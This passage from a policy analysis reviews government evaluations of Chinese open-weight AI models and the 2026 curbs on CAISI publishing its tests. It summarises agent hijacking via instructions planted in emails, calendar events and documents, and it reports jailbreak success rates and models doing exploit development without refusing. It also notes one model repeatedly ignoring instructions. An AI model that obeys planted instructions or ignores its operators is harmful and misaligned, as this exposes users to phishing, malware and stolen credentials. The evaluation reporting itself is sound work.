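CAISI regards the held-back tests as more trustworthy because developers cannot have trained on them, and the pattern fits that view. But PortBench and CTF-Archive also require long stretches of independent work with tools, and DeepSeek's model may be worse at that. A private test of short science questions would help distinguish these explanations, but the suite does not include one. The mathematics tests add little because every model in the table scores above 90%.

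The weighting is also a problem because cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in V4 Pro's results, and each counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. CAISI also ran only some of the 285 cyber puzzles and used its statistical model to estimate V4 Pro's results on the rest.

A single capability score can hide differences between domains, as with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI rated its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. CAISI estimated its cyber capabilities separately and found them similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2.

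Both figures fell well short of the model's reputation. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the excitement about a Chinese model that could match the agentic abilities of Opus 4.8, and Z.ai placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%. CAISI's standard errors give a 95% interval of about 7 to 31 points for that 19-point difference. Opus 4.8 therefore has a clear lead of uncertain size, though outsiders have to take the test itself on trust.

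The cyber result is easier to check because its benchmark, ExploitBench, is public. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it using 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI gives a standard error of 0.9 points for GLM-5.2, which can apply only to benchmark accuracy. Two weeks after finishing that report, CAISI and its British counterpart reported a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark.

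### Cost

In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. Seven months later, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the comparison because CAISI excluded any that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers charge). CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved.

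UK AISI found a much larger cost difference using a different comparison. It took cyber tasks that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, and at advertised prices each task cost $0.28 with V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5. CAISI had compared V4 Pro with the cheapest American model of similar general ability, which is the comparison a buyer needs. UK AISI's figure is more useful for judging how far the price of an attack has fallen.

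### Hijacking, jailbreaks and refusals

An attacker hijacks an AI agent by planting instructions in something it will read, such as an email. In the 2025 tests, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in a simulated environment. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

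GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks across four malicious tasks and three routes (email, calendar events and documents), and none worked. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test is weak evidence for a ranking because it covered only one task and one route, with five runs. Still, the two reports together are evidence against generalising the 2025 result to all Chinese models.

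The findings on refusals are less reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, and even the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks tended to make the model's answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which allowed up to 300 turns of work on an attack. The 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, which an attacker could leave out, while the ExploitBench tasks resembled ordinary security research.

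In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer looks as dangerous as a correct one. Users can also remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, which could then answer more often and in more detail than it did in these tests.

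### Political content

CAISI's 2025 report also measured how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models did. NIST's announcement did not give the rate for either group, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the problem was common or rare.

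For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI enlarged the question set and published rates. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, a rate similar to R1-0528's, and with 7% in English. A company using it only in English would therefore get far fewer such answers. CAISI did not include this test in its reports on V4 Pro or GLM-5.2.

### Whether the conditions were equal

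In the capability tests for GLM-5.2, CAISI tried to treat the models alike. It switched off the American models' external filters and left every model's own refusal training in place. The agents had the same budgets on most tasks and used the same general-purpose software. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores as a check. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

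The same token budget costs different amounts for different models. UK AISI estimated that a cyberattack run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so $85 would pay for about 70 runs with V4 Pro. A model that reasons at length may also reach a token limit before it finishes, which would make it look less capable than it would with a higher limit.

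CAISI's safeguard tests deliberately treated the two groups differently, testing the American models with all the protections of their public versions and the Chinese models as downloads without added protections. This is the right comparison for a company choosing between a subscription to an American service and a Chinese model on its own servers. It doesn't show how safe Z.ai's own online service is, because CAISI did not test that service and warned that its results might differ. It also doesn't show whether Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, because CAISI did not test the safeguards of an American open-weight model under the same conditions. The American models in those tests were versions of Opus and GPT-5.5, which are all closed.

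### The British estimate

In the summer of 2026, UK AISI published its own measurement, limited to cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to problems that require ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. The second used "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. The main range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts at it.

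| Model | Measured by | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Its own choice of benchmarks | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Cyber range | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
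| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Cyber range | Just under 7 |

CAISI and UK AISI both matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to Opus 4.6 using largely different tasks, and this agreement is the best support for either estimate. UK AISI's headline estimate is a little generous to V4 Pro, which did worse on the cyber range than Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and not at the frontier even when new. UK AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and because a model that stalls on one may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

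A gap measured in months also doesn't show how far the frontier moved in that time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had measured. So GLM-5.2 could be four months behind in June and still score less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. UK AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

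July's joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why defenders should consider what a model can do as well as how it compares with other models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Yet it completed the whole attack on "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts. That network had no active defenders, but many small organisations have none either.

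### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights by about two weeks for more security checks. It also initially limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai's own figures suggest a large improvement. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the model's ExploitBench score as 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. That score is not comparable with the 21.4% that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2, because Z.ai used different agent software and, according to its notes on *GLM-5.3*, credited the model with everything it achieved on a task across three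 versions of the test.

Other testers also found the model strong. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, a security research firm. This was the firm's best result for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

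Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while all of them failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was partly testing its own product, so the comparison deserves some caution. But CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which never refused to work on an exploit.

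### Buyers, researchers and competition with China

A firm that wants an AI agent to read its email can use the series to look up how easily attackers hijacked each model, and a hospital's security staff can estimate how soon today's best hacking tools will be available to anyone. Researchers get the formula, the token budgets and several benchmarks they can run themselves.

The reports also serve a policy of competing with foreign AI. When Lutnick released the first one, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's results supported the first claim at the time. They supported the second only in part, since a badly protected model puts its users at risk wherever it comes from. The announcement also listed as a finding that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, which matters more to a government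 worried about market share than to someone choosing a model.

The 2026 reports are drier in tone and include results that did not suit the minister's argument, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. This is decent evidence that the mandate did not determine the measurements, though it did influence which models CAISI wrote about. NIST lists no standalone evaluation of an American model since the joint test of o1 in December 2024. American models appear in the series for comparison, so a buyer can learn that their safeguards beat GLM-5.2's but gets no full report on where they fail.

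The mandate did not ensure full coverage of the Chinese models either. In his June 2025 mission statement, Lutnick asked for a search for hidden backdoors, which may be where buyers most need a government's help, but the reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no such test.

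## The deleted testing agreements and the halt to published assessments, spring 2026

CAISI published reports on Chinese models but almost none of the results from its tests of American models, which it ran under voluntary agreements. In spring 2026 the White House began to limit what the centre could tell the public. Documents support only part of this account, and the rest comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. None of the press accounts discussed here quotes a written instruction.

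| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20–23 April | Collin Burns starts as director and the White House removes him | Unnamed sources, who disagree on details |
| 23 April | The Commerce Department picks Chris Fall instead | Department spokesman |
| 5 May | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Government notice; one company's own statement |
| By 11 May | The notice disappears from the website | A reporter's check of the site |
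| May, or soon after | The White House orders the deletion and tells staff to stop speaking publicly | Unnamed sources |
| By 9 June | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes its next assessment | The report itself |

### Two directors in a week

Burns, a researcher, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a Commerce spokesman confirming Fall's selection.

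Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work. Mitchell's sources told her that he was still "in the onboarding process" when the department picked Fall, and she corrected an earlier version of her story in which he was to leave CAISI. The Washington Post's sources, in a passage that appears in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), said that Burns began on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Both accounts could be true, since new employees often spend their first days on paperwork. It is harder to tell who made the decision. A Commerce official told Mitchell it was the department's, whereas the Post's sources attributed it to the White House.

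According to the Post's sources, as reported by MeriTalk, the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. As a recent Anthropic employee, Burns would have had a conflict of interest whenever CAISI tested the company's models, but he could have recused himself from those tests. Much the same objection applies to anyone who has recently helped to build a frontier model.

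### The terms of the May agreements

On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, was discussing a rival plan in which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local governments. CAISI announced its three agreements the next day.

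A copy of NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, survives. The agreements allowed CAISI to evaluate the companies' models before and after release and to do related research. NIST said developers "frequently" gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies could take part in the tests, and gave feedback through the TRAINS taskforce.

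The agreements also supported testing in classified environments. NIST's wording allows this testing without requiring it, but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there.

Axios had reported in March 2025 that xAI already had an agreement with the institute. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, also from Axios, cites a spokesperson as saying that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. CAISI therefore had current agreements with five large American developers.

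The notice contained no terms on how long testers would have with a model, what would happen if they found something alarming, or whether CAISI could publish the results. It described the purpose as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements and keeping the government informed. Nothing in it indicated that assessments of Google's or xAI's models would be published.

Microsoft announced its agreement separately. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's plans to develop datasets and test procedures with CAISI and NIST for probing unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse. Microsoft also signed a parallel agreement with UK AISI and promised to share what it learned from both.

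### The deletion

Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters on Monday 11 May that the link to the notice led to an error message. The link later redirected to CAISI's website. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately responded to her questions. The notice is still missing from NIST's list of CAISI's news, which runs to late November.

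Two days later, a source told Axios that CAISI's staff had been instructed, without explanation, to take the page down. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) linked the episode to a struggle over whether testing belonged in the Commerce Department or the national-security agencies.

The fullest account came in late August, when Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, cited unnamed sources who told CNN that the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. The White House then told CAISI to step back and to stop communicating with the public and even meeting with other agencies. Axios' source and CNN's sources disagree about whether the White House gave a reason. It may have given one to CAISI's managers, who did not pass it on, or the reason may have emerged later.

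A third possible motive was fear of espionage. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that several unnamed federal officials had questioned pre-release access because foreign spies might target it. That fear is a reason to guard the models carefully or not hold them at all, but it does little to explain the deletion, because the press had already reported the terms and Microsoft had published its own account. The planned order is a better explanation, since a public commitment to test models at CAISI would have made it more awkward to give the work to someone else.

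Removing the notice did not cancel the agreements. In July, CAISI published results for Anthropic and OpenAI models that it had tested with their external filters switched off, so at least those two companies were still cooperating. There is less public evidence about what CAISI did with the three companies named in the deleted notice.

### The June instruction

Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It made the Treasury, the NSA and CISA responsible for a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order.

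Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story. The Journal's anonymous sources named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. They expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

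Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She told the Journal that implementing Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about the instruction later that month, but he cited the Journal, so his letter is not independent confirmation.

The Journal described narrower restrictions than CNN, which reported that staff could not even meet with other agencies. The two accounts may cover different weeks. Any ban on meetings had presumably ended by October, when CAISI, the NSA and CISA published joint guidance on AI incidents.

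The government left CAISI's June 2025 mandate as it was, and the centre could carry out the testing in it without publishing anything.

### Forty evaluations completed, about five published

Critics of the halt sometimes overstate what the public lost. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, credited CAISI with "a public track record of more than forty evaluations". The figure comes from the deleted notice, in which NIST wrote that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", including some on models that were still unreleased, but did not claim that CAISI had published them.

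By then the centre and its predecessor had published about five evaluations. In 2024 they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with Britain. The other evaluations covered Chinese models, starting with three from DeepSeek in September 2025, followed by Kimi K2 Thinking, and then DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

Five out of 40 is one in eight, and the share made public may be even smaller. In the notice, "such evaluations" refers to work under agreements with developers, and CAISI did not need an agreement to test the Chinese models. If the 40 covers only work under agreements, the public had seen full reports on just two of those evaluations, both from 2024. However, NIST did not define an evaluation, and tests of three versions of one model might count as three evaluations. Developers also sometimes mention government tests when they release a model, so outsiders knew a little more than these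 reports contained.

Most of the secrecy predated the halt. When the Journal's story appeared, the centre had not published a standalone assessment of an American model for almost 18 months. But the instruction took away the centre's freedom to resume publishing them, and moved that decision from a standards agency to the White House.

### What NIST published afterwards

NIST's list includes three model assessments from after 9 June, all of Chinese models. CAISI also continued to write guidance, and NIST's other programmes remained active. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on the AI Technology Evaluation, a system that is to provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. In November, NIST announced a report on a May meeting that more than 400 people had attended (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). A week later, it released a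 draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents (NIST, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Publication | Published by | Results for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Yes, with named American models for comparison |
| 23 July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 | CAISI and UK AISI | Yes |
| 27 July (press report) | AI Technology Evaluation platform | NIST | Planned |
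| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Yes |
| 16 October | Practices for AI incidents | CAISI, NSA and CISA | No |
| 2 November | Report on the incident workshop | NIST | No |
| 9 November | Draft taxonomy of attacks | NIST | No |
| 24 November | Draft practices for uplift studies | CAISI | No |

CAISI's partner Scale also published DualChem in October.

The gap before the first of these publications is weak evidence of a complete halt. CAISI published nothing on a model for the 11 weeks between 1 May and 17 July, but it had earlier gone about five months between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, and NIST released it nine days later. Officials may have spent that time clearing it, though some of the delay was ordinary editing, because the report includes a market value for Z.ai from the day of release.

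That report is also the best evidence that the pause did not cover every result for an American model. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's scores with those of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It had tested the three American models with the companies' external filters disabled, which ordinary customers cannot arrange. So five weeks after the reported halt, CAISI was publishing cyber results that depended on special access to American models.

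Two readings fit these facts. The instruction may have covered only standalone assessments of American models, or of those CAISI had tested before release. Or it may have stopped every assessment until officials made an exception for Chinese models, which CAISI had to report on under the AI Action Plan. The difference would matter less to a buyer than to a historian, since in either case no report devoted to an American model appeared.

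Garance Burke of the Associated Press, however, wrote in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published on 8 November, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, that is wrong, because CAISI had published the GLM-5.3 assessment seven weeks earlier and the incident guidance three weeks earlier, and it published its draft on uplift studies on 24 November.

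Burke's later wording is more accurate. She said Congress had begun asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely "certain AI systems" performed. If she meant American systems, she was right that no reports were appearing, but "suddenly" is doubtful because the centre had already gone a long time without publishing one. NIST's list also shows no model assessment of any kind after GLM-5.3, so publication had stopped again by November, whether or not anyone had ordered it.

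### The case for secrecy

Security officials worried most about Mythos. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, the model had found more than 10,000 software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Security officials argued that intelligence agencies, not civilian standards bodies, should evaluate such models before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, but Commerce officials objected.

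Who runs a test can be decided separately from who reads the results, and CAISI could already test in classified settings. The case for keeping a particular result secret depends on what it would reveal.

Unfixed flaws are the clearest example. A model that attacks real software during a test may find a hole that nobody has patched, and testers may find a jailbreak that works on a model with millions of users. Publishing such details before a fix helps attackers. But the danger usually falls once the fix is out, and many tests never create it. ExploitBench, for example, uses flaws that already have patches, and its scores contain no instructions for exploiting them.

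Published results can also show attackers which model to choose, yet CAISI kept publishing such results about Chinese models. It reported in July that GLM-5.2 had refused none of the exploit-development tasks it was given, and UK AISI and CAISI reported the same weakness in Kimi K3. Nobody can recall or fix those models once they have been downloaded, whereas an American company can fix a closed model within days.

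The selection of reports after June looks more like a policy on Chinese competition than a consistent rule about dangerous information. Officials could answer that the GLM-5.2 report told attackers little, because anybody can download the model and discover its weaknesses in an afternoon, while only someone with special access can measure an American model without its filters. This is a fair point, but knowing what a model can do without its filters is of limited use to an attacker who cannot get past them.

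Publication can also expose the test itself. A developer might train its next model on the questions, and a foreign intelligence service might work out from them what American agencies know about a weapons programme. To reduce these risks, CAISI published scores in the GLM-5.2 report but withheld several sets of questions. It described its 30 malicious cyber requests only by type, such as sabotage and evading defences, and gave even less detail about the biology questions. This protects the method reasonably well but, as with DualChem, makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

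Some test results probably have to stay secret permanently. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government can adequately measure certain risks, "like whether AI models know and might leak classified information". If a model failed that test, publishing the result would show foreign agencies where to look for such information. Adler called CAISI essential for this work and thought the government had not used it to its full potential.

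Losing access to models is a more practical worry, because a company that expects a damaging report may send its model late or not at all. This might help explain why the centre had published so little on American models even before June. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the May agreements, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the Journal's story. As reported in the press, neither statement committed a company to accepting bad publicity.

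### The case for publishing

Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, accepted much of the security case in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy. He called the NSA's expertise critical and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or attack systems with malicious prompts and poisoned data (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He still asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the security agencies and, "to the extent possible", allow the publication of its research.

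Budd's main argument was that open findings help later researchers and support the companies and laboratories that build tests. NIST did go on publishing methods, and anyone can comment on its draft on uplift studies until February. An official could reply to Budd that researchers need the methods more than the results, but a method is hard to judge until someone has seen it work. CAISI's formula for turning scores into months seems sound as written, but readers can see only from the published scores how heavily CAISI's conclusion about DeepSeek V4 Pro depended on three benchmarks.

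Publication also exposes errors. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI acknowledged that its scores on a well-known software repair benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. Readers can compare the figures and decide how much to trust them. In a classified process, CAISI can still consult other agencies' experts through TRAINS. These experts may know more about weapons than any outside critic, but they work for the same government and cannot take a disagreement to a journal or newspaper.

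Published assessments also help the people who use the models. Budd praised the DeepSeek reports because businesses could use them to avoid unsafe Chinese products. Such reports largely survived the halt, but they still did not cover the American models many businesses depend on. In her AP story, Burke compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set standards. The comparison is imperfect because a crash rating, unlike some AI test results, does not help anyone cause harm. It works better for ordinary failures, such as an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email, because customers can guard against those once they know about them.

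Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's senior technical expert on AI security, told Gold that frontier models should be "treated as dangerous materials" and that the country needs government testing standards. His comparison supports some secrecy about results but is a poor argument for hiding the rules, because laboratories that handle dangerous viruses follow published safety rules even when details of their research are restricted.

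The administration has kept its rules private too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A classified technical threshold might reasonably be withheld, but it is difficult to see how attackers would benefit from learning which companies must do what, and by when.

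### Delay, redaction and summaries

Governments do not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and the testing units have already tried several arrangements in between.

The simplest option is to delay publication, as the American and British institutes did in 2024, when they published their findings on o1 13 days after its release. Delay works especially well for unpatched flaws. Security researchers commonly give a software maker a fixed period, often 90 days, before they disclose a flaw. Without a fixed period, the company or the agency can put off publication indefinitely. The June instruction was reportedly a pause while the government implemented an order, and none of the accounts gives an end date.

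Redaction is better than deletion for information that stays dangerous. When Britain's institute withheld its biology findings on o1, readers still knew that a test had taken place and could ask a minister about it. They can't do that if an agency removes all mention of a test.

Averages can hide the weaknesses of individual models. In the text of their Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI gave averages for the "most cyber-capable" American models without naming them. Those models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. That average is enough for a defender who wants to know how quickly attacks are improving, but it is less useful to a buyer, because it could come from two similar models or from one that completed all 32 steps on every attempt and another that stopped at step 25.

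The developer can also publish the account itself. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the British and American units worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses. Both companies then wrote about the work. This approach gets weaknesses fixed quickly and keeps developers cooperative, but a company can leave out whatever embarrasses it. A government unit could limit this by publishing a short list of the models it has tested, the dates and subjects of the tests, and whether the developer fixed the most serious problems. Such a list would contain nothing an attacker could use, and it would have settled the confusion over the 40 evaluations.

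In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA encourage developers to be similarly open about incidents.

Under any of these arrangements, somebody must decide which results are too dangerous to release. CAISI's scientists know the tests, developers know which flaws they have fixed, and security agencies know what hostile states are looking for, but each also has reasons other than danger to withhold a result. Trump gave the director of the NSA the power to decide when to share the classified assessments under Executive Order 14409 with developers and researchers.

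## Executive Order 14409 and the classified review of frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before the first report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The three-page order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks.

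Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days to complete two model-testing tasks. The first was to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".

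### Leaders and advisers

| Role under Section 3 | Officials |
|---|---|
| Lead the work | Treasury Secretary; defence secretary, through the NSA; homeland security secretary, through CISA |
| Advise on the work | White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology adviser; Commerce Secretary, through NIST |
| Decides what counts as covered | Director of the NSA |
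| Advise on that decision | National Cyber Director; science and technology adviser; director of CISA; other defence officials |

NIST appears in the second row but not in the fourth, and the order does not mention CAISI. CAISI, the unit with the most experience of testing frontier models for the government, can therefore influence the design of the benchmarks through NIST, its parent agency, but has no guaranteed say in which models they cover.

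The sentence that gives the NSA director his power is loosely drafted. It assigns him "such a determination" after an instruction to set the threshold and share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Read strictly, the phrase refers to setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which includes a policy memo on the order, interprets it as also covering the verdict on each model. This is probably how the process works, since the order assigns the verdict to nobody else. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) interprets the phrase as a power to decide when to share the assessments.

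Section 3 also rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause restricts only Section 3, while Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

### The 90-day draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, with the heads of large AI companies invited to watch. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, he told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared it would harm American companies in their competition with China.

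The draft leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints it in full. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that it is nearly identical to the signed order. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model instead of the signed order's 30, and it had the lead agencies consult NIST's director directly instead of through the Commerce Secretary.

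The draft was less strict than some accounts suggest. The leaked text neither gives CAISI a formal mandate nor creates reporting requirements, although The Next Web reported that it would have done both. The draft already included the clause against mandatory licensing in May. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits that clause to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, and Ryan Baasch, an economic official.

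Sacks also played a large part in the postponement. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that he took the industry's concerns to Trump the night before the ceremony. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. Sources told Semafor that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the order and found allies among economic officials and the vice president's staff. Politico also reported a more mundane explanation, that some chief executives couldn't attend.

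The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, according to Fortune (2026). More than 60 conservative leaders, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, had urged Trump to sign. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein, observed that even an order with no mandatory authority "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls".

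Sacks dropped his opposition once the window fell to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). BGR says some in the industry had wanted 14 days, and Axios reports that others in the negotiations wanted the scheme to be mandatory. The 30-day window looks like a compromise between these positions. None of the accounts mentions an estimate of how long the tests would take.

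Trump's worry about China had some basis. CAISI had put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind the American frontier, and a three-month delay would use up more than a third of that lead. But a developer normally spends some weeks on its own tests before a release, and the government could review the model during that time, so the delay would usually be shorter than the window.

The shorter, 30-day window is probably long enough to run automated cyber tests, but not always long enough to fix the flaws they uncover. Developers customarily get 90 days to fix a single software flaw, and a model like Mythos can find thousands.

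### A developer's route through the process

Suppose a company finishes a closed model on 1 March. It plans to give the model to a bank and a hospital group on 1 April so they can find and fix weaknesses in their systems. It plans to release the model to the public on 1 May.

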